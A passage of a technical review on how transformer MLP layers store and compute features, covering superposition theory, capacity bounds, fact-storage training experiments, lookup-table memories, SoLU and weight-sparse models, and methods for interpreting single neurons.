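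With 1,000 active features, the noise on a single readout rises to 0.29, and about 4% of absent features look present, which is 40,000 false positives if the model represents a million features. With a threshold of 0.5, avoiding false positives among $N$ features when $k$ are active takes about $8k \ln N$ dimensions, or 5,500 for 50 active features out of a million. The number of active features therefore matters much more than the total number.

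These figures assume that the overlaps have random signs. In an unlucky combination, 50 features could all push a readout the same way, and ruling out every such combination requires a wider vector. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on how wide it must be. A single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the vector needs only a width proportional to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor, but one MLP layer cannot do this search.

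### Toy models of superposition

To find out whether training makes use of this room, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data in 2022. Each input is a list of $N$ features. A feature is absent with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $d$ dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

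Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $I_i$ is the feature's importance in the loss $L$. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the $d$ most important features, because interference from any extra feature would add more to the loss than representing that feature would remove.

An example with two features in one dimension shows what the ReLU changes. Suppose the first feature points in the positive direction and the second in the negative direction. If only the first is present, with strength 1, the two readouts are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the reconstruction is perfect. Errors occur only when both features are present and partly cancel. If the features are equally important, each is present with probability $p = 1 - S$, and $b$ is zero, then the average loss is $p^2/3$ when both are stored and $p/3$ when one is dropped. At $p$ = 5%, storing both gives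 one twentieth of the loss. Shi and colleagues note that a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained in this situation, however sparse the features are.

In the best-known result, a network stores up to five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features are dense, it gives perpendicular directions to the two most important and does not store the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two opposite pairs and does not store the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature with strength 1 adds −0.81 to the readouts of the two features farthest from it and 0.31 to those of its two neighbours. The ReLU removes the negative interference. A slightly negative $b$ reduces the positive interference, and longer feature vectors compensate for what $b$ subtracts from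 the active feature's own readout.

In larger toy models, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a feature that shares a dimension with one pointing the opposite way scores 1/2. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few values that correspond to regular shapes, such as 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a similar quantity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives. These fractions can add up to no more than the number of dimensions, and in the paper's models many features receive either a full dimension or nothing.

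The number of features that the toy models learned grew in proportion to $d$ rather than exponentially, because Elhage and colleagues held $p$ fixed, so adding features also increased the number present at once. With $p$ fixed, results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, limit $N$ to roughly a constant times $d/(p \ln(1/p))$. If that constant is 1, the limit is about 22 features per dimension when each is present 1% of the time, and 145 when each is present 0.1% of the time. A model can approach exponential capacity only if the added features are so rare that the number present at once hardly grows.

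Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of this work, so there is little doubt about the results for toy models. How well they apply to language models is much less clear. Elhage and colleagues built their toy models with conditions that favour superposition, with sparse features, more features than dimensions, and known importances. The network's only task is to copy its input. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regular shapes were partly a peculiarity of this set-up. The Redwood researchers also found that the boundaries between the regimes look quite different with other activation functions, which is a reason for caution in applying the results to gated layers.

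Later theory has relaxed some assumptions. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) allows some features to be more common than others, and finds that the loss falls as the frequencies become more uneven. But the main evidence that the toy models are realistic is still that they reproduce patterns seen in real networks, such as layers that contain both clean and polysemantic neurons. This evidence is weak, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. The interference in real models' weights has to be measured separately.

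### From storing features to computing them

The toy models only store and recover features, whereas an MLP layer computes new ones. Theorists often study logical ANDs, the operation that the Michael Jordan neuron performs. A layer could compute the AND of every pair of $N$ yes-or-no features by using one neuron per pair, with the formula $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. For 1,000 features, this takes about 500,000 neurons.

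Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to compute the AND of every pair of $N$ features with far fewer neurons than one per pair, when $N$ is large and few features are present at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. To find the AND of features A and B, a later layer averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If A and B are both present, every one of these neurons fires. If A is present but B is not, a neuron fires only when its subset contains another active feature, which is rare, so the average stays near zero.

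The required number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log N$ if each input feature has its own coordinate, and roughly as $\sqrt{N}$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These formulas describe growth for very large $N$. In the first case, the proof uses a width proportional to $(\log N)^8/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Even without the $\varepsilon$ and the constant factor, this is about 5 million neurons for 1,000 features, ten times as many as the simple method needs. For a million features, it is 1.3 billion, compared with 500 billion for the simple method.

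The interference would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with error-correction layers, which push each feature's value back towards 0 or 1. A network of width $d$ can then imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, if few of the circuit's values are active at once.

They also proved that a wide enough layer with random input weights already makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. A linear probe trained to detect "A and B" in a layer's activations may therefore succeed even if the model never uses that combination.

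*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) counts possible tasks to prove limits that apply to any architecture. For instance, a network might have to rearrange $N$ features into a specified order. There are $N!$ possible orders, and each requires different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least $\log_2(N!)$ bits, or about 18 million bits for a million features. A similar limit, proportional to $N \log N$, holds for computing $N$ chosen ANDs, even if the network gives wrong answers on some inputs.

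If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the weight matrices are square, a network needs at least about $\sqrt{N \log N}$ neurons to compute $N$ features. So $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features, far fewer than the exponential number they can represent. This limit is consistent with the result of Hänni and colleagues, because computing every possible AND is a single fixed task. Their layer makes all the ANDs available, but a later layer still needs parameters to select the ones it uses.

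Adler and Shavit also built a network that nearly reaches the limit, with about $\sqrt{N}\log N$ neurons and $N \log^2 N$ parameters. For inputs that appear in only a few ANDs, they assign each output a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and send both of its inputs to that set. The neurons in the set fire only when both signals arrive. Different sets overlap, which causes noise, but averaging over a whole set keeps the noise small. Inputs that appear in many ANDs would cause too much interference with this method, so the network handles them with other methods.

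The basic construction assumes that at most two input features are active at once. Allowing up to $v$ active features multiplies the number of neurons it needs by a factor that includes $2^v$, so the guarantee is useless in practice with 50 active features.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives actual constants for how wide a vector must be for threshold units to compute the AND of every pair of features stored in it, when the feature directions are random. The width depends on whether the expected number of errors must approach zero or the whole set of outputs only has to be correct with high probability, and on whether the threshold is 1.5 or the best possible value. For 50 active features out of a million, the paper's leading-order formulas give widths from about 9,300 to 14,200, a range that includes GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions. The estimate for reading single features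 was 5,500, so computing with pairs takes roughly twice the width. The formulas cover only the width of the vector, and every AND still needs its own threshold unit.

All of these constructions show what suitable weights could do, but as Shi and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that training finds them. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a network trained to compute all pairwise ANDs, whereas the theoretical designs use sparse connections.

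### Facts as associations

A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" is an association between an input and an output, and theorists can ask how many such associations a layer can store. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, gave each of $N$ inputs a random vector $e_x$ and each possible output a random vector $u_y$. The simplest memory is a single matrix that adds up the associations:

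$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the correct output for input $x$. Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ gives $u_{f(x)}$ plus noise from the other associations. Each of them contributes about $1/d$ to the score of a wrong answer, because its contribution is the product of two chance overlaps, one between input vectors and one between output vectors. The total noise is then about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which is small as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$. A matrix with $d^2$ parameters can therefore store about $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $d$ if the input vectors are perpendicular.

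This result requires every input to have a different answer. When many inputs share an answer, their noise adds up to raise that answer's score, and the capacity can fall to about $d$. An MLP layer with $n$ neurons can store about $nd$ associations, again up to logarithmic factors, so its capacity is also proportional to its number of parameters. Adding neurons increases the capacity without widening the residual stream.

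Nichani and colleagues then studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. In one solution, the attention heads copy "France" and "capital" to the last position, where the MLP layer looks up the pair. The number of MLP parameters must then be roughly proportional to the number of facts.

The model can also store the facts in its attention weights, without an MLP layer. One part of the attention layer maps "France" to the sum of all answers about France, and another maps "capital" to the sum of all capitals. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. However, the residual stream must be wide enough to hold all the answers in each sum.

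Nichani and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory. They trained models of many shapes and found that the number of facts a model could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. On a dataset of 1,024 facts, a model could trade MLP parameters for attention parameters, or the reverse, and keep its accuracy close to 100%. It always needed some attention to pick out the relevant tokens. A counting argument like Adler and Shavit's shows that no design could do much better, since storing $N$ random facts with $M$ possible answers takes at least $N \log_2 M$ bits.

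So MLP layers are not special as a place to store facts, at least in this model, and only experiments on trained language models can show where the facts are stored. The theory also assumes that the facts are random, but real facts have regularities that a model can exploit. For example, most people born in France speak French.

### What the theory predicts about single neurons

The privileged basis in an MLP layer favours giving each feature its own neuron, while a shortage of neurons forces some features to share. To study the balance between these pressures, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the compressed layer of their toy model, which turned its coordinates into neurons. They trained 1,000 networks at each setting, with ten features and five neurons, and examined the one with the lowest loss:

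| How often each feature is present | How the best network used its five neurons |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature per neuron, five features ignored |
| 20% to 50% | Three neurons with one feature each, two sharing three more |
| 15% | Two neurons with one feature each, three sharing five more |
| 12% | One neuron with one feature, four sharing six more |
| 5% to 8% | All five neurons sharing eight features |
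| 4% or less | Each of the ten features represented by a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so in the last row every feature can have a different pair.

A weakness of this model is that the ReLU does nothing useful for a network that only has to copy its input. Elhage and colleagues trained another network to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, so the network could handle only 20 features if they didn't share neurons. When each feature was present 30% of the time, every neuron responded to one feature. At 1%, some neurons responded to one feature and others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several. The most important features tended to have dedicated neurons. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

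If language models behave in the same way, common and important features should often have their own neurons, while rare ones, such as facts about obscure people, should share neurons. Many neurons in the absolute-value network also had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron would appear to have a single clear meaning to someone who read only the texts that activate it most strongly, because the other features would activate it more weakly.

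Elhage and colleagues also expected less superposition in mixtures of experts, where the extra neurons give rare features less need to share.

The capacity results leave open how features should be arranged over neurons. In Adler and Shavit's construction, an output channel contains a number of neurons proportional to $\log N$, so each feature belongs to a small group of neurons. In the MLP memory of Nichani and colleagues, the neurons have random input weights, and each neuron's output vector is a weighted sum over all the stored facts. No neuron in that layer has a meaning by itself, yet the layer stores nearly as many facts as its parameters allow. An MLP layer could therefore store facts very well even if its features did not line up with neurons at all.

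Polysemantic neurons can also arise when neurons are not scarce. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and say it can occur alongside the kind caused by scarcity. A network's weights are random before training, so two features may by chance have their largest weight on the same neuron. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this would happen to about five pairs. Training can then strengthen the overlap. For example, a penalty on activations can push each feature to concentrate on a single neuron, and two features that start with their largest weight on the same neuron may both end up there. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

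The effect may depend on the training data. In the set-up with the activation penalty, two features are never present in the same input, so sharing a neuron does no harm. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing would cause errors that training could reduce by separating them. Many features in language do occur together, but two rare, unrelated features might almost never do so.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothesis that dropout, which adds noise during training by switching off neurons at random, can also make neurons polysemantic. A network trained this way benefits from keeping copies of a feature on several neurons, and those neurons may then carry other features too.

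Which of these causes dominates in real models affects how hard it would be to give each feature its own neuron. If neurons are scarce, doing so would require a much larger layer or reduce performance, but if the sharing is incidental, a different initialisation or training method might remove much of it with little loss of performance.

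## Training experiments: changing, shrinking or removing the MLP layers

When training lasts long enough, small transformers store about as many facts per parameter without MLP layers as with them. This suggests that facts are in MLP layers largely because most of the parameters are there. With shorter training, models with MLP layers store more, and models whose MLP layers stay at their random starting values memorise much less. Changing the layers has also made neurons easier to interpret in small models, but one method may have hidden some features and another made training far less efficient.

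### How much a parameter can store

Measuring how many facts a model has learned from web text is hard because nobody knows how many facts the text contained or how often each appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead generated short biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Random facts can't be predicted, so their information content is easy to calculate. A person's attributes take 47.6 bits, and a name takes another 3 to 14, depending on the number of people.

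The number of bits learned per parameter is then

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\,\big(\log_2 M - \ell_{\text{name}} + 47.6 - \ell_{\text{attributes}}\big)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of people and $M$ the number of possible names (160 million). The two $\ell$ terms are the model's losses, in bits, on a name and on a person's attributes. If the model knows all the attributes, $\ell_{\text{attributes}}$ is zero and each person's attributes count for the full 47.6 bits. If it can only guess, $\ell_{\text{attributes}}$ is 47.6 and the last two terms cancel.

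When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varying words, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, almost regardless of depth and width. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit. After some extra training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they had learned to answer questions about the other half. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

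*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random sequences of tokens instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ can be encoded in $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the saving compared with 11 bits is what the model has memorised. As the dataset grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

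*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels. In each of these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, as the theory predicts, but the number of bits per parameter depended on the task and the training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for language models. At 2 to 3.6 bits, Llama 3.1 8B could hold 2 to 3.6 gigabytes, which is less than 0.002 bits for each of the roughly 15 trillion tokens in its training text. A model with so little capacity per token has to rely mostly on general patterns, and Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text begin to generalise once their capacity is full.

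### Do MLP layers store facts better than attention layers?

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their experiment with several changes to the MLP layers of a GPT-2-style model:

| MLP layers | Capacity per parameter, 1,000 appearances | Capacity per parameter, 100 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 2 bits | About 1 bit |
| Shrunk, apparently to a quarter of the usual size | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
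| Removed | Unchanged | More than 1.5 times lower |
| Gated, as in Llama | About the same | Up to 1.3 times lower |
| Split into 32 experts | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

These figures are per parameter. A standard block without its MLP layer keeps only a third of its weights, and so about a third of its total capacity. To make up for this, the model needs about three times as many attention layers, or wider ones. With enough training, the attention layers then store as much as the MLP layers would have. This agrees with the theoretical result that attention parameters can replace MLP parameters.

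The results of Morris and colleagues are also consistent with this, although they did not set out to compare the two kinds of layer. The sizes of their models imply that MLP layers held only about 10% of the parameters in a one-layer model with a width of 32, where most of the rest were embeddings, and about 61% in an eight-layer model with a width of 256. At 16-bit precision, the first model stored 3.93 bits per parameter and the second 3.65. If MLP weights could store much more information than other weights, the second model should have stored clearly more bits per parameter.

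The form of the layer matters more when training is short. With 100 appearances per fact, models without MLP layers fell behind, so MLP layers seem to make facts quicker to learn. A fairly small MLP layer was enough to provide this benefit, which could matter in practice because ordinary training text mentions many facts only rarely. Gated layers learned more slowly than plain ones, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to less stable training. Shazeer's experiments had favoured gating, but they measured the loss on ordinary text, where rare facts contribute little.

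The mixture of experts gives the clearest evidence that MLP weights store facts when a model has MLP layers. Each block has $64d^2$ expert weights and $4d^2$ attention weights. At about 1.5 bits per weight, the block stores roughly $105d^2$ bits. Even if every attention weight held 2.3 bits, the highest rate in the standard models, the attention layer would hold only about $9d^2$ bits. The experts must therefore hold about nine tenths of what the blocks store, even though each token uses only one or two of the 32 experts.

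### Freezing parts of the model

Researchers can also freeze a layer's weights at their random starting values, instead of removing the layer, and train everything else. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard Llama-style model with three variants that had frozen parts. One had frozen MLP layers. Another had frozen query and key matrices, so it could not learn directly where to attend. The third replaced the attention pattern with a fixed random matrix, so information moved between positions in the same way for every text.

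For the retrieval task, the model saw up to 30 key-value pairs, followed by one of the keys, and had to give the matching value. A harder version required several lookups in a row. For the memorisation task, the model had to learn a random value for each of 262,144 keys. There were 512 possible values, so each pair held 9 bits of information.

| | Standard | Frozen MLP layers | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random attention |
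|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Repeated lookup | 99.99% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Memorisation | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Trainable parameters in the memorisation test | 790,400 | 394,880 | 724,352 | 724,736 |
| Bits memorised per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

Attention and the MLP layers seem at first to have separate roles. Finding information in the text requires attention that responds to the text, but a model can still do it with random MLP layers. Memorisation is impaired most when the MLP layers cannot learn.

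The parameter counts complicate the second point. Freezing the MLP layers removed half of the trainable parameters, so if only their number mattered, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%. It fell to 19%, which suggests that MLP layers have a special role. Freezing the queries and keys removed only 8% of the trainable parameters, yet accuracy fell to 69%, a loss of 11 bits per frozen weight, compared with 4.8 for the MLP layers. Both are well above the 2.98 bits that the standard model stored per parameter, so what each part stores cannot simply be added up. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers contribute most to memorisation but depend on attention to do it well.

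The result for frozen MLP layers seems to conflict with that of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models without MLP layers memorised just as much per parameter after long training. However, Dong and colleagues' models had to learn despite the noise that their random, frozen layers added to the residual stream, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no such layers. Freezing may therefore exaggerate how much memorisation depends on MLP layers. The models in the memorisation test were also very small.

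MLP layers can learn more than associations. When attention is random and fixed, training mainly changes the embeddings, the value matrices and the MLP layers. Models trained this way still learned to add ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, and they classified restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative slightly better than the standard model (92.6% compared with 90.6%). They were much worse at language modelling, with a log-perplexity of 3.73 on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.78 for the standard model and 3.07 for the model with frozen queries and keys. The main language-modelling comparison did not include a model with frozen MLP layers.

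### Moving storage into lookup tables

Geva and colleagues describe an MLP layer as a key-value memory that compares its input with every key. Looking up a fact this way takes a lot of computation, so some designs replace or supplement MLP layers with much larger memories, of which each token uses only a few entries.

The layers in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) have several million keys and values, which the model learns in training. For a query vector $q$, the layer finds the set $I$ of the $k$ best-matching keys and returns a weighted average of their values:

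$$y = \text{softmax}(K_I\, q)\, V_I$$

*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) builds each key from two shorter sub-keys to avoid comparing the query with millions of keys. Two lists of 1,000 sub-keys define a million keys, and the layer can find the best combinations from the best matches in each list. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory layer outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast.

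DeepSeek's Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, doesn't search for matching keys at all. It takes the last two or three tokens and uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to turn them into row numbers in a large table of learned vectors. For "Princess of Wales", for example, the model can fetch stored information about the whole phrase directly. Different phrases sometimes share a row, so the model uses eight hashes for each phrase length and joins the results. A gate then compares the retrieved vector $e$ with the residual stream $h$:

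$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot\text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the retrieved information by $\alpha$ before adding it, so an entry that does not fit the context can have little or no effect.

Cheng and colleagues asked how a mixture of experts should divide its parameters between experts and a lookup table indexed by two or three tokens. They fixed the total number of parameters and the number used per token, and varied how they split the rest between the two. With 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was 1.725 when all of the rest went to experts and 1.711 when about a fifth went to the table. Even with about 60% in the table, the model was roughly as good as one with experts alone, but it got worse as the experts' share approached zero. The table can thus provide much of what the extra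 experts contribute, but not all of it.

They then compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters, one of which had fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The table raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 48.8% to 50.7%, and on PopQA, a similar test, from 19.2% to 19.4%. The gain on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, was larger, from 50.9% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers having less to do. In an ordinary model, it can take six layers for the vector at "Wales" to represent Diana, Princess of Wales, rather than the country or the title. With a table, the representations in layer 5 most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without one.

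Switching the table off after training reduced the TriviaQA score to 29% of its normal value, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts, although they note that a model trained with a table may behave erratically without it. The model trained without a table did almost as well on TriviaQA, so experts can store nearly as much of this knowledge. Training apparently puts facts wherever they are easiest to store and retrieve. In an ordinary transformer, that is likely to include the MLP layers, but a model with a different design could store the same facts elsewhere.

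A table also makes one part of interpretation easier. Researchers have to work out what a neuron responds to, but the formula determines which phrases lead to each row. But a row shared by several unrelated phrases is polysemantic by design.

### Softmax Linear Units

Other experiments aim to change how features are arranged rather than how much a layer stores. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage features from spreading over many neurons. They replaced the usual activation function with

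$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

so that each neuron's activation depends on how large the others are. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore gets through, and a feature spread over many neurons becomes much weaker.

On its own, this change made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers then added a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole set of activations to a standard size. With this addition, models with up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size.

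To measure interpretability, three of the researchers looked at 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages on which it was most active. They counted the neuron as interpretable if, within a minute or two, they found a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but the old activation function fell about halfway between the two, so the new function accounted for only part of the gain.

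The change was especially useful in early layers, where the team had made almost no progress. They found, for example, separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which responded to the English word.

The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have let the model use features spread across many neurons again. If no feature with its own neuron is active, all the activations are small after the SoLU, and the LayerNorm enlarges them again. To check this, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. Among the weaker activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and not blinded.

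Elhage and colleagues saw the loss and recovery of performance as the first real evidence for superposition, though only circumstantial. If models need more features than they have neurons, forcing each feature onto its own neuron should hurt performance, and letting features share neurons again should improve it. A simpler explanation is that the LayerNorm may also have helped by making training work better, which is why the team originally added it.

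The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure. It uses only the strongest activations, so it would miss weaker secondary meanings like those in the toy network that computed absolute values. The 60% figure is therefore best read as the share of neurons with a clear main meaning. An activation function that favours large activations may raise this share without reducing the number of meanings per neuron.

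### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. The researchers also required about three quarters of the activations to be zero.

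The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a search algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it fixed at its average value. On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, which shows that the rest of the network could not easily replace it.

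One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for it has only nine connections and uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. The first neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections have other uses.

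Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model leave out the second closing bracket. The full model made this mistake when the researchers tried longer lists. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than ablation alone, but this circuit runs through attention layers, so it is little help in understanding MLP neurons.

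The team analysed only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some but not all of the components kept a single meaning across all the training text. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had more neurons, with fewer connections each, and they performed better and were easier to interpret. This is what one would expect if a shortage of neurons causes much of the sharing, but it does not rule out other causes.

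With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser models have simpler circuits but a higher loss. They are also extremely inefficient to train, and the researchers had not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The researchers do not expect such models to match the best dense ones.

### From specially trained models to ordinary ones

Training experiments can show what a kind of layer is able to do. Models without MLP layers can learn biographies, so attention layers can store facts. Attention layers have a third of the block weights in an ordinary GPT-2, but they may not hold a third of its facts, because a model with both kinds of layer might use them quite differently. Finding out requires interventions on that model.

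Facts may not divide neatly between layers. Allen-Zhu and Li found that, in models near their full capacity, removing the last of $L$ layers could destroy much more than $1/L$ of the knowledge. They compare this to a combination lock on a safe, which needs every part of the code to open. It is therefore hard to infer how much a layer stores from how much knowledge the model loses without it.

Clean training data also inflates the capacity figures. When seven eighths of the training text was biographies that rarely repeated, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. With a special token before the useful text, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. An ordinary model trained on web pages probably stores less than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter, and how much less depends on the data as well as the layers.

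Gao and colleagues have tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary dense one. They train the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training aims to make these translations accurate and to preserve the dense model's predictions when part of the computation runs through the sparse model. The results are preliminary. If the method works well, it will show that the sparse model's MLP layers turn inputs into outputs much as the dense model's do. The bridges do not connect the neurons inside those layers, so the dense model could still compute the same outputs in a different way.

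## Observation: what single neurons respond to

In ordinary language models, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or the word "weather". Surveys with strict criteria find that at most a few percent of neurons do this, but those with loose criteria find a pattern in nearly every neuron. Most descriptions of neurons are based on the texts that activate them most strongly, which can differ greatly from the other texts that activate them.

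### Reading the top examples

The usual method is to run a large collection of text through the model, read the 20 or so passages on which a neuron is most active, and describe what they share. This works for any neuron and doesn't require guessing beforehand what it detects.

Studying a neuron through the examples that activate it most strongly is limited because they are a tiny and unusual sample. A neuron that fires on 1% of 10 billion tokens fires 100 million times, so its top 20 examples are one in five million of those.

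*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes an early neuron in Pythia 70M, a small open model, that fires on "factors" in "prime factors" but also on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those examples would mistake the neuron for a detector of a German word fragment.

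### Patterns that people recognise

Geva and colleagues used top examples to test their view of neurons as key-value pairs. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, for a total of 160 out of 65,536. For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and noted any pattern that at least three of them shared. Every neuron had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples.

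In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. One neuron's top examples, for instance, all ended in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. Geva and colleagues checked this by deleting the last token from the top examples of 1,600 neurons. This changed activations less in the upper layers, which suggests that neurons there depend less on the exact final word.

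Three examples out of 25 is a lenient threshold, and only one person labelled each neuron. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also fits polysemantic neurons better than keys with one meaning each, though some of the patterns overlap. One neuron in layer 5 had two patterns, "ends with the word 'press'" and "related to news".

Geva and colleagues also multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. If a neuron stores a pattern and what usually follows it, the highest-scoring token should often be the one that came next in the neuron's top example. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The test is strict, because many different words can follow the same pattern, but the result still supports the key-value view only in the upper layers. The projection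 may fail in early layers because they may not represent tokens with the same directions as the last layer.

Single neurons rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most strongly was not the top token of any of its neurons. In 60% of the cases where it did match a neuron's top token, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of".

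### Searching for neurons that match a feature

Researchers can also start from a feature and look for the neurons that represent it. They can do this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons or even one. They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

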